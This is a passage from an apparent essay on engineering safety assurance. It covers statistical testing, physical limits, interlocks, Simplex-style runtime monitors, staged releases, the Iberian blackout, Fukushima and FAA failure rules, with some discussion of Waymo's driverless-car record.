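The industry also learns from its accidents. After two de Havilland Comets crashed in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress at the corners of the rectangular windows had caused cracks that pressure tests had missed. Airliners now have oval windows. Such lessons remain useful only while designs stay much the same.

Downer contrasts this with Concorde, which had a new wing shape, new alloys and a much higher speed and cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, in July 2000. Even if all 50,000 flights had been safe, the rule of three would have shown only that the crash rate was below about one in 17,000 flights. For ordinary airliners, an estimate that Downer cites implies a risk of death of about one in ten million per flight. A clean record would therefore have been compatible with a risk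 hundreds of times higher than that.

One crash is little evidence for an exact rate. With 95% confidence, Concorde's true crash rate could have been as low as one in two million flights, still about five times the ordinary risk. The comparison supports Downer's view that Concorde was less safe than conventional airliners, but it doesn't show that the new design was the reason.

Even small changes to a proven design can be dangerous. The Boeing 737 had been in service for half a century when two of the new MAX version crashed in 2018 and 2019, after Boeing added software that could push the nose down. Long service does not reveal every weakness in an existing design either. *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics* (Learmount, 2025) reports that European and American regulators required a software fix across the Airbus A320 series, one of the most widely used airliner families.

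### Waymo's record

Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, has one of the largest published records of a system controlled by AI. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. In total, they were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate.

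Chance cannot explain a difference this large. Waymo chose the method of comparison, and its main adjustment was to raise the human crash figure, because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo overall, with 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a longer period and a different type of crash.

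For injuries on city streets, then, testing has worked as described in premise 3. Nobody had to list the ways a driverless car can hurt people before counting how often it happened. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The rate of these crashes is 95% below the human rate, with about three crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate of fatal accidents at a little over ten per billion miles, which would mean about three in the distance Waymo had driven. A fleet only as safe as the average driver would have about a 1 in 15 chance of covering that distance without a fatal accident. Even a record with no fatal accidents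 would therefore fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that Waymo was safer than average.

To show that its cars were ten times safer, Waymo would need about three billion miles without a fatal accident, 11 times as many as it had driven. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, thought even a tenfold improvement would be "nowhere near good enough" for the public. A hundredfold improvement would take 30 billion miles to show. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but only if much the same mistakes cause both.

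The record also depends on where the cars drive. Analysts caution, according to Quartz (2026), that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures for human drivers in Waymo's comparison leave out freeways, so the 82% does not measure safety there.

That gap became important in November 2026. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) mentions a video of a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the repeated entries into construction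 zones an imminent hazard. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

According to Fortune, Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The incidents would therefore not have appeared in its injury figures, although workers in a closed lane were in obvious danger. If people are lucky or the situation is rare, an injury rate can stay low for a long time while a hazard like this goes uncorrected.

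The three cars that drove into one closure also show why a fleet's miles are not fully independent tests. Poor signs might have misled any driver, but cars with the same software are likely to misread them in the same way, much as Ariane 5's two computers failed on the same number. If 100 such cars meet one confusing closure, Waymo learns less than it would from 100 different closures. Total mileage can therefore overstate the evidence about rare situations.

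Shared software also lets Waymo correct every car with one update. But each update creates a new version, and miles driven on the old version are evidence about the new one only if the update has not made anything else worse. According to Technopolis News, the construction zone incidents continued despite corrective steps taken after similar incidents on 18 May.

The DMV's restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. If, for example, its cars had been entering one in every 1,000 closures they met, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a new version does better. It could simulate many of them, but the results would count only if the simulated closures were as varied and confusing as real ones.

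## Bounding: limiting what a system can do and how far damage spreads

No one had to work out why Waymo's driverless cars misread construction closures before California barred the cars from freeways. A car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. Premise 4 relies on limits like this one, which guard against many failures at once, including some that nobody has thought of.

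Engineers do three different things under the name of bounding:

- They limit behaviour, so that a system cannot enter a dangerous state. A relief valve does this for a pressure tank.
- They limit the spread of damage. A fire door does not prevent a fire, but it can keep the fire in one room.
- They analyse a worst case. Instead of studying every possible flood, for example, they choose one at least as severe as all those they want to cover, and show that the plant survives it.

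A worst-case analysis does not restrain anything, so its value depends on the choice of event. The nuclear industry calls the worst conditions that a plant must withstand its design basis (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*). A natural event may exceed the design basis, as the 2011 tsunami did at Fukushima. The chosen event may also be the worst in one respect but not in another. Before the Three Mile Island accident, American safety analysts concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe because they believed that a plant able to survive this could survive a smaller leak. The leak at Three Mile Island was a small one, through a valve that had stuck open, and it misled the operators because one water-level reading rose while the reactor was losing water.

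### Physical limits and interlocks

Suppose a waterworks treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour, and its chlorine arrives through a line too narrow to carry more than 4 kg an hour. The water can then contain at most 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, which is the American limit for drinking water. The line prevents a higher dose even if the software has a bug, a valve sticks or an operator is careless.

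If a pump stops and the water flow drops to 250 cubic metres an hour, the same 4 kg of chlorine gives 16 milligrams per litre, four times the limit, even though the chlorine line is working as designed. The narrow line lets engineers rely on one assumption, that at least 1,000 cubic metres of water pass every hour, instead of a long list of predictions about valves, software and operators. They must still check that assumption, but this is much easier than completing the list.

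They could guard the assumption with an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless a certain condition holds. A microwave oven has one that stops it from running with the door open. At the waterworks, an interlock could shut off the chlorine whenever a meter shows too little water. Safety would then also depend on the meter, which can fail. If the interlock shuts off the chlorine while people are still drinking the water, bacteria can survive. The narrow line doesn't prevent too little chlorine either, because it sets a maximum but no minimum.

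A limit on the rate still lets the total grow for as long as the leak lasts. At 4 kg an hour, a leak that nobody notices for a day releases 96 kg. If the line draws from a 50 kg container, the total cannot exceed 50 kg.

The radiation therapy machine Therac-25 shows what can happen when a manufacturer removes interlocks. The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. It could seriously harm a patient if it fired the strong beam with the target out of the way. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result.

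In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced the accidents to more than one software fault. One fault could make the software miss a correction to the treatment type if the operator made it within about eight seconds. Another made the software skip a safety check whenever a counter passed 255 and returned to zero. Testing was unlikely to find either fault.

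The Therac-20 also had the first of these faults. Students learning to use the machine at the University of Chicago kept blowing its fuses, and a physicist there later linked this to the same software error. No patient received an overdose, because hardware interlocks stopped the beam from firing. The interlocks had protected patients for years against a fault nobody knew about, but they had also helped to hide it. The manufacturer could easily have taken the Therac-20's clean record as evidence that its software was safe.

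### A simple controller behind a complex one

Interlocks work well when the dangerous condition is easy to state. This is harder for a moving machine, where the danger of a command depends on the machine's speed, its position and what it can still do afterwards. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed Simplex for such cases. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor hands control to a simple, trusted controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes Simplex as a way to change a system's software while the system is running.

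*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not change, add or delete any. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to test whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct no matter who wrote the fast program or what mistakes it contains.

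This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. In control systems, though, it may be impossible to check whether a command is the right one. Sha therefore has the monitor check only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, and allow the command if it could.

The monitor must therefore act well before the danger point. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's work, makes the comparison with a car, which a driver can't save by braking just before it hits a wall. For a delivery robot, the right moment is easy to calculate. If the robot moves at speed v, the monitor and brakes take time t to respond, and the brakes then slow the robot at a constant rate a, it stops within

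vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, the delay is 0.1 seconds and the brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 0.2 metres during the delay and 1 metre while braking. The robot therefore stops in time if the monitor overrides the planner (the program that chooses the route) whenever an obstacle is 1.2 metres away. The calculation is the same whether the planner has a wrong map, a programming error or a kind of fault nobody has seen before.

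| Speed (metres per second) | Distance needed to stop (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.4 |

A fixed limit of 1.2 metres would leave the robot stuck in a crowded shop. A monitor that accounts for speed can let it come closer if it slows down.

The calculation depends on assumptions about the brakes, the floor and the obstacle. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop. If the monitor still acts at 1.2 metres, the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. With normal braking, the robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.65 metres in that time, so the monitor has to act at 2.85 metres. To make the limit hold in all these conditions, a designer has to use the worst braking and the fastest approach, and accept a slower robot.

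Engineers can test a monitor by fault injection, as they test backup computers. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop 1 in 10,000 of those mistakes. The robot then has an accident about once in 10 million hours. Testers could support the 1 in 10,000 figure by staging 30,000 realistic mistakes and finding that the monitor stops them all. At one mistake a minute, this would take 500 hours.

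Sha lists what engineers must still verify. The complex software must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, both must act in time, and the simple controller must work despite the faults the designers have assumed. This is a much smaller job than verifying the complex software. Foo sets out the simple model Sha used to show why it matters where the effort goes. In the model, a program is more likely to fail if it is more complex, and less likely if programmers spend more effort on it. If a program built with the whole budget works with probability 0.9, one built with a third of the budget works with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. Three such programs with a majority vote are right with probability 0.82, so splitting the budget lowers reliability. For very good programs, voting does better in the model, but only because the model assumes that the versions fail independently,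 which Knight and Leveson's experiment had contradicted. Sha preferred to spend part of the budget on one small program that engineers can fully check.

The Boeing 777 has two sets of flight control software for a similar reason. The normal set is new and complex. The other uses rules Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. Sha recommends that the new software keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the old rules can handle.

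The complex component can also be a human. After an operation, a patient may have a pump that gives more painkiller at the press of a button, and a large enough dose could be lethal. Engineers cannot verify the patient, as Sha puts it, so the pump must be safe whatever the patient does. If it gives 1 milligram at a time and then disables the button for ten minutes, the patient can get at most 6 milligrams an hour by pressing the button.

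Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted many of its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to guard against pilot failure. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, and if a crash is imminent it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. By the early 2020s the air force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

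A pilot may fly into the ground after passing out, losing all sense of which way is up, or concentrating too hard on a target. The system handles all of these without distinguishing between them, which illustrates premise 4. Its designers put saving the aircraft third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. It therefore acts only at the last moment, since pilots would probably switch off a system that kept interfering with low flying. We can't calculate a failure rate from the number of saves alone, and the people who counted them had built or bought the system. But an unconscious pilot in a dive has few other ways to survive. The system cannot climb away if the engine has failed, and it cannot avoid a tower that is missing from its map.

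### Keeping damage in one place

Some failures get past every limit on behaviour, so designers also divide systems into parts that can fail separately. The textbook chapter *Safety* lists this containment among the classic techniques of safety engineering. Ships have had watertight compartments for centuries. The Titanic had 16 and could float with the first four flooded, whether the water came from a collision, a grounding or a leak. The iceberg opened more than four. The walls between compartments were also too low, so as the bow sank, water spilled over them from one compartment into the next. The designers did not need to predict much about what would cause a hole, but they did make an assumption about its length.

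Software companies can get a similar effect by releasing an update in stages, first to a small share of machines and then to more if no problems appear. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a file without staging it. The file told CrowdStrike's software how to recognise a new kind of attack. According to the company's later analysis, the software expected 21 values and received 20, so it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them needed repair by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

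If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines, it could have stopped at about 85,000 crashes without anyone foreseeing the missing value, because the computers failed as soon as they used the file. CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The computers of customers who did so crashed too, because the choice didn't apply to these files. CrowdStrike had reason to release them quickly, since a customer without the newest file may be open to the newest attack. After the crash, it began releasing these files in stages too.

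Staged release stops only faults that appear early and on the machines in the first group. If 1,000 machines run an update without trouble, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that it crashes fewer than 0.3% of machines like them. Across 8.5 million machines, that could still mean almost 25,500 crashes. A program that fails only on 29 February will pass every stage of a release in March, then fail on every machine the next time that date comes around.

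### The single-loss rule and the Iberian blackout

Electricity grids cannot be divided so neatly, because their parts depend on one another to keep running. Operators instead require the grid to keep working after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion, because a grid with N elements must work with N − 1. A grid with 1,000 elements needs only 1,000 checks, far fewer than checking every pair would take. Computers repeat these checks automatically, often every five or ten minutes, according to EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry. The rule combines worst-case analysis with a limit on the spread of damage, and it applies whether lightning, a fire or a digger caused the loss.

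On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the official report of March 2026. The official panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators found no single cause. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the collapse the first European blackout due to excessive voltage.

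The voltage of a grid depends partly on what engineers call reactive power. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down, so the voltage rises if such equipment disconnects or absorbs less. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, and did not respond to the voltage. In the half hour before the blackout, operators had also reduced exports and connected more lines to calm two episodes of oscillation. These measures worked, but they raised the voltage. Then events moved quickly:

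| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing another 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
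| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

The three disconnections removed about 2,010 MW of generation. Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage for the others until more of them disconnected. A shortage of power did not start the collapse, because the continental European grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW.

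The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that events had "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion" and that the first plants had disconnected when they should not have. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the operators' calculations had shown the grid to be secure against any single loss throughout the morning. Both statements may be true, but they cast some doubt on the N-1 rule. The first large disconnection was the loss of one transformer, which an N-1 secure grid should survive. The voltage was already rising for other reasons, so that loss may not have been enough on its own to cause the later ones. But within 20 seconds the grid had gone from one loss to many, and the calculations had not shown that this could happen.

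Albustami and Taha (2025) explain why in *The Iberian Blackout*. The usual programs remove one element from a model of the grid, let the model settle, and check whether the lines are overloaded or the main voltages out of range. They don't check whether the voltage would rise far enough before the model settles to trigger protective relays, the switches that disconnect a power plant when its own voltage gets too high. At Granada, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) side of the transformer was within the permitted range, at 417.9 kV, just before the transformer disconnected. EPRI reports that fast changes on that side had led to excessive voltage on the other side, where the grid operator's limit did not apply.

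Spain's voltage limit could leave little or no margin before power plants began to disconnect. Most of continental Europe keeps such lines below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some relays were set even lower than the rules allowed, and Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements.

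Red Eléctrica blamed these plants, and also conventional power stations that had not absorbed as much reactive power as they should. The panel confirmed both complaints but found weaknesses in how Spain ran its grid. Operators had to manually switch on the large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of the coils' capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. EPRI adds that Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling generators for the day of the blackout than for any other day of 2025. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it.

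The grid's last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers when generation falls short. It worked as its designers intended, but they had planned it for power shortages, and this time the hazard was high voltage. Cutting off customers does not lower the voltage and can raise it, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids caused only a brief disruption in a small part of south-west France and no significant disturbance elsewhere in Europe. The lines across the Pyrenees disconnected automatically once the Iberian grid had fallen out of step with the rest of the European grid. This left Spain and Portugal without support from neighbouring grids, but it stopped the collapse from spreading across the continent.

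Albustami and Taha think that nobody could easily have predicted the blackout minute by minute, but that its mechanism was visible beforehand in the thin margin, the badly set relays and the plants that did not respond to the voltage. People could have identified the hazard even though they could not have listed every failure mode, but nobody had set a limit that covered it.

Albustami and Taha also used simulations to test what the relays contributed. In the worst event for each of three model grids, 11, 4 and 17 plants disconnected. When they removed the relays from the models, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the voltage at which a relay would have acted. The relays that protected each plant had therefore spread the failure through the grid. Removing them from a real grid would expose expensive equipment to damage, so a better remedy is to have plants respond to the voltage, which reduced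 the disconnections to 2, 0 and 1. The official panel recommends the same change, and Spain has begun to make it. Acosta (2026) reports in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* that by the end of October 2026, Red Eléctrica had enabled renewable plants with a capacity of 15,000 MW to provide voltage control, about 46% of those capable of it.

### When stopping is not safe

Disconnecting is a safe state for a single solar plant, but it is a disaster for the grid when thousands of plants do it at once. Designers who give each part its own safe state may overlook this danger because it appears only in the system as a whole. A fleet of driverless taxis that stop in the road whenever they can't determine how to proceed poses the same problem. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but a hundred may block a fire engine.

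Aircraft, life-support machines and power grids cannot be switched off in use without causing harm, so their monitors need a fallback other than shutdown. The F-16 system returns control to the pilot with the aircraft climbing, which gives an unconscious pilot some time but is safe only if the pilot then wakes up. A monitor without a good fallback can at best select the less harmful option. Limiting the system gradually may also help, for example by slowing a robot before it has to stop.

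Even where a safe state exists, the monitor has to detect the danger. Suppose the robot's planner and monitor share a camera, and 5% of the planner's dangerous mistakes happen because the camera doesn't show the obstacle. The monitor will miss all of these, so the robot has an accident about once in 20,000 hours instead of once in 10 million. If the designers expect the lower rate and let the robot go faster because of it, the monitor may be worse than none. The calculation and the remedy are the same as for backups with a common cause of failure. Here, the remedy is to give the monitor a different sensor, such as a bumper or a laser.

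A different sensor is not always enough, because a monitor can be simple only if the dangerous state is simple to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a driverless car's monitor has to recognise other vehicles and people on the road, which is hard to do without the same kind of AI that the car itself uses. Nuclear engineers have an easier task because they can limit a reactor's pressure, temperature and flow without detailed measurements of its core. Premise 4 therefore applies only in some cases, and it may not apply to AI agents whose harmful actions look much like useful ones.

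A limit can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software was meant to push the nose down when it was too high, but it relied on a single sensor. In the crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, false readings from that sensor made the software repeatedly push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Boeing's revision limits the software itself, which now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the reading becomes too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

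Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of about a fifth of all websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 after a file exceeded a limit in its software. The software uses this file, which is updated regularly, to tell human visitors from automated ones. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, explained the cause in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. The software accepted at most 200 features, or characteristics of a visitor's traffic, to limit the file's memory use. The file usually had about 60, which seemed to leave plenty of room. Then a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries, which pushed the file over the limit. The software crashed instead of rejecting the file, and visitors to many websites saw error messages for about three hours.

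The limit kept the file from using too much memory, but Cloudflare's programmers had not prepared a sensible response for when the software reached that limit. The software could have kept using the previous file, which was only minutes old and worked well. An older version of the software, which some customers still used, did not crash. It scored every visitor as a likely robot, so websites that blocked robots turned away some humans, but other websites kept working. The same faulty file therefore caused a serious failure or a minor one, depending on how the programmers had told the software to handle it.

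Cloudflare had also sent the file to its whole network within minutes, as CrowdStrike had done with its own. A new file appeared every five minutes, and at first only some were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers initially suspected an attack. Afterwards Cloudflare decided to check its own files as strictly as those from customers, and to add more switches for turning off a single feature everywhere. It also began reviewing how each part of its traffic software behaves when an error occurs. Engineers can do this without knowing what will cause the error. They can find out what the software does with a file that is too large without foreseeing the change to the database, but they have to test the software beyond its limit as well as within it.

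## How nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry combine the methods

A limit can fail, so where lives are at stake, engineers try not to depend on a single protection. They use defence in depth, a series of protections that are each meant to work if the earlier ones fail. Unlike redundant pumps, which all do the same job, these protections usually do different jobs. At a nuclear plant, for example, pumps cool the reactor, a strong shell holds in whatever escapes from it, and an evacuation plan protects people nearby if the shell leaks.

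The best-known illustration of this approach is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A danger gets through only if holes in every slice line up. Some holes open briefly when a pilot or operator makes a mistake. Others, such as a poor design or a shortage of staff, may stay open for years before anyone notices.

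Holes can line up because one event disables several protections at once, which the picture does not show. Suppose three protections each miss one danger in 100. If they miss independently, one danger in a million gets past all three. But if one danger in 1,000 is a flood that disables all three, slightly more than one danger in 1,000 does harm, about 1,000 times as many as if the misses were independent. The beta factor describes the same problem for identical backups.

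In Reason's own account, a cut in the maintenance budget can open holes in every slice at once, which partly fills this gap. But a manager who knows only the picture may count the slices without asking what they have in common. The picture also doesn't show that real protections can damage one another, as the relays at Spanish power plants did in the 2025 blackout.

### Nuclear power's five levels

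The nuclear industry used defence in depth for decades before it agreed on a standard form. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) traces the present five levels to a 1988 report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international safety standards for nuclear plants. The aims in this table follow a summary in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

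| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent departures from normal operation | Careful construction and maintenance |
| 2 | Detect and control departures | Controls that correct a rising pressure |
| 3 | Prevent damage to the reactor core | Emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit the consequences of an accident | The containment, a strong shell around the reactor |
| 5 | Limit the harm from radioactive releases | Evacuation |

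Level 1 is largely quality assurance, level 3 relies on redundant pumps and generators, and the containment is a form of bounding.

For level 3, engineers use worst-case analysis. They choose a set of design-basis accidents, such as the sudden break of a large pipe, and must show that the safety systems could cope with each one, even under pessimistic assumptions.

The analysis doesn't show whether the design is safe in accidents worse than those chosen. This matters more when conditions deteriorate quickly beyond the limit. A building may survive an earthquake somewhat stronger than its designers assumed, but a wave slightly higher than a seawall can flood everything behind it.

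### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and all three shut down automatically. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but its emergency diesel generators started as intended.

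The IAEA's 2015 report on the Fukushima Daiichi accident found no sign that the shaking had affected the plant's main safety features, although it was stronger than the designers had assumed. They had allowed generous margins for earthquakes but no comparable margin for floods. The seawalls were meant to stop a tsunami of up to 5.5 metres. They held back the first wave, which arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake and reached 4 to 5 metres. About ten minutes later a second wave reached 14 to 15 metres and flooded the site.

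Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators, at Unit 6, kept running. Tokai University (2025) lists 11 that stopped and leaves out one of the two at Unit 4.

The designers had used some diversity. Most of the generators were cooled by seawater from pumps on the shore, which the wave wrecked, but three were cooled by air. The flood does not seem to have damaged any of these three, but it filled the basement that held the switchgear for two of them, the equipment that connects them to the plant. The third stood in a separate building on higher ground and was the only generator the plant could still use.

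According to the IAEA, the flood caused failures at the first three levels of defence at once. It also removed most of what the operators needed for level 4. Batteries should have powered the controls and instruments for eight hours, but in Units 1, 2 and 4 the water disabled them within about 15 minutes. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or the water level in the reactors.

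Unit 1 had a cooling system that worked by gravity, without pumps. The operators had paused it just before the wave because it was cooling the reactor too fast. Some of its valves closed automatically when they lost control power. Closing is a safe response to a broken pipe, but here it blocked the cooling the reactor needed.

The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and radioactive material escaped. Level 5 worked in part, as the authorities extended the evacuation zone from 2 to 20 kilometres in about a day. But the emergency centre that should have coordinated the response was only 5 kilometres from the plant. Earthquake damage made it hard to use, and within days radiation forced its staff to leave.

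Units 5 and 6 avoided this outcome. Nearly a decade earlier, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had installed power lines between neighbouring reactors, so the surviving generator at Unit 6 could also supply Unit 5. The lines linked the reactors only in pairs, so Units 1 to 4 could not use that generator.

Nobody could have listed this whole sequence in advance, but some people had foreseen the hazard. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible, but TEPCO had made a trial calculation using a model that a government research body proposed in 2002, and obtained wave heights similar to those of March 2011. TEPCO was still evaluating the result when the tsunami came, and had added no protection.

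TEPCO could also have protected the plant without predicting the wave. Watertight rooms for the switchgear would have helped against any flood, including one from a burst pipe, which the plant's risk assessments had also left out. Building higher would have helped too. The ground at Fukushima Daiichi was originally about 35 metres above the sea, but the builders dug much of it away to make room for the reactors. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres, but it stood almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

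Japan set up a new nuclear regulator in September 2012. Its rules, in force since 2013, require stronger protection against any single cause that could disable every safety function, a new assessment of the earthquake and tsunami risk at each plant, and equipment for dealing with a damaged core. Other countries reported in 2014 that they had improved their plants' power supplies, prepared for longer losses of power and cooling, and planned for accidents at several reactors at once.

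A new assessment of tsunamis is still a prediction and may again be too low, but other changes depend less on prediction. The American nuclear industry body INPO (2012) concluded that plants must prepare for "the unexpected", including conditions beyond the design basis. American plants now keep portable pumps and generators away from the reactors, and crews can connect this equipment whatever has cut off the power.

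### Aviation's rule about single failures

The FAA's August 2024 rule for new designs of large aircraft sorts failure conditions by how much harm they could do and sets a maximum probability for each class. The accompanying guidance gives approximate numbers for these limits.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
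| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The guidance traces the last figure to British regulators' work on Concorde. They took one severe accident per million hours as typical, attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, and divided the resulting 1 in 10 million among an assumed 100 catastrophic conditions. The fleet calculation that Thomas repeats also assumes 100 conditions, so the two derivations are less independent than they seem. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed to it have been acceptably safe, but it does not treat meeting the figure as sufficient. If experience shows that a catastrophic condition can happen, the FAA will not approve the design, even if the calculation is favourable.

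Under a separate requirement, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Designers must assume that any one part will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability". Suppose an aircraft would crash if a certain bolt broke. The engineer must change the design even if the bolt is expected to break only once in ten billion hours, which is ten times better than the target.

The FAA does not accept such calculations for single failures because it considers them unreliable. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, which is too long for anyone to test. If a catastrophe requires two parts to fail independently on the same one-hour flight, each part can fail about once in 32,000 hours without exceeding that overall rate. Engineers can confirm the rate for each part in about 95,000 hours of testing without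 a failure.

The calculation works only if the two failures are independent. FAA guidance treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Failures of two computers running the same program would therefore count as one failure unless the manufacturer could show that no programming error would stop both. Butler and Finelli found that testing cannot establish independence, so engineers have to look for shared causes, and they may overlook one.

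The ban on catastrophic single failures leaves some room for judgement. A manufacturer need not consider a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it may not use a probability calculation to make that case. Other regulations instead cover the breakup of engine disks, which caused the crash of United Airlines Flight 232. Designers cannot always make an aircraft survive the flying metal, so they must reduce the danger as far as they can.

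Another provision of the 2024 rule would have covered the ash cloud of 1982. If all the engines fail at any point in a flight, the pilots must still be able to control the aircraft and land it without exceptional skill. The manufacturer must meet this requirement even if no one can explain how all the engines might stop.

### A hidden failure plus one more

The main change in 2024 concerned hidden failures, which nobody notices when they happen. The reserve slide in the Boeing 737's rudder control could fail this way.

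In 1991 a thrust reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed in flight over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The FAA attributes the accident to a combination of two failures. It later ordered airlines to fit a third lock to the reversers, so that three failures would have to coincide for a reverser to deploy in flight.

An average can hide this kind of danger. Each combination in the table below averages one catastrophe per billion hours, but the new rule permits only two of the combinations.

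| Chance that the hidden failure is present | Rate of the second failure per hour | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Yes |
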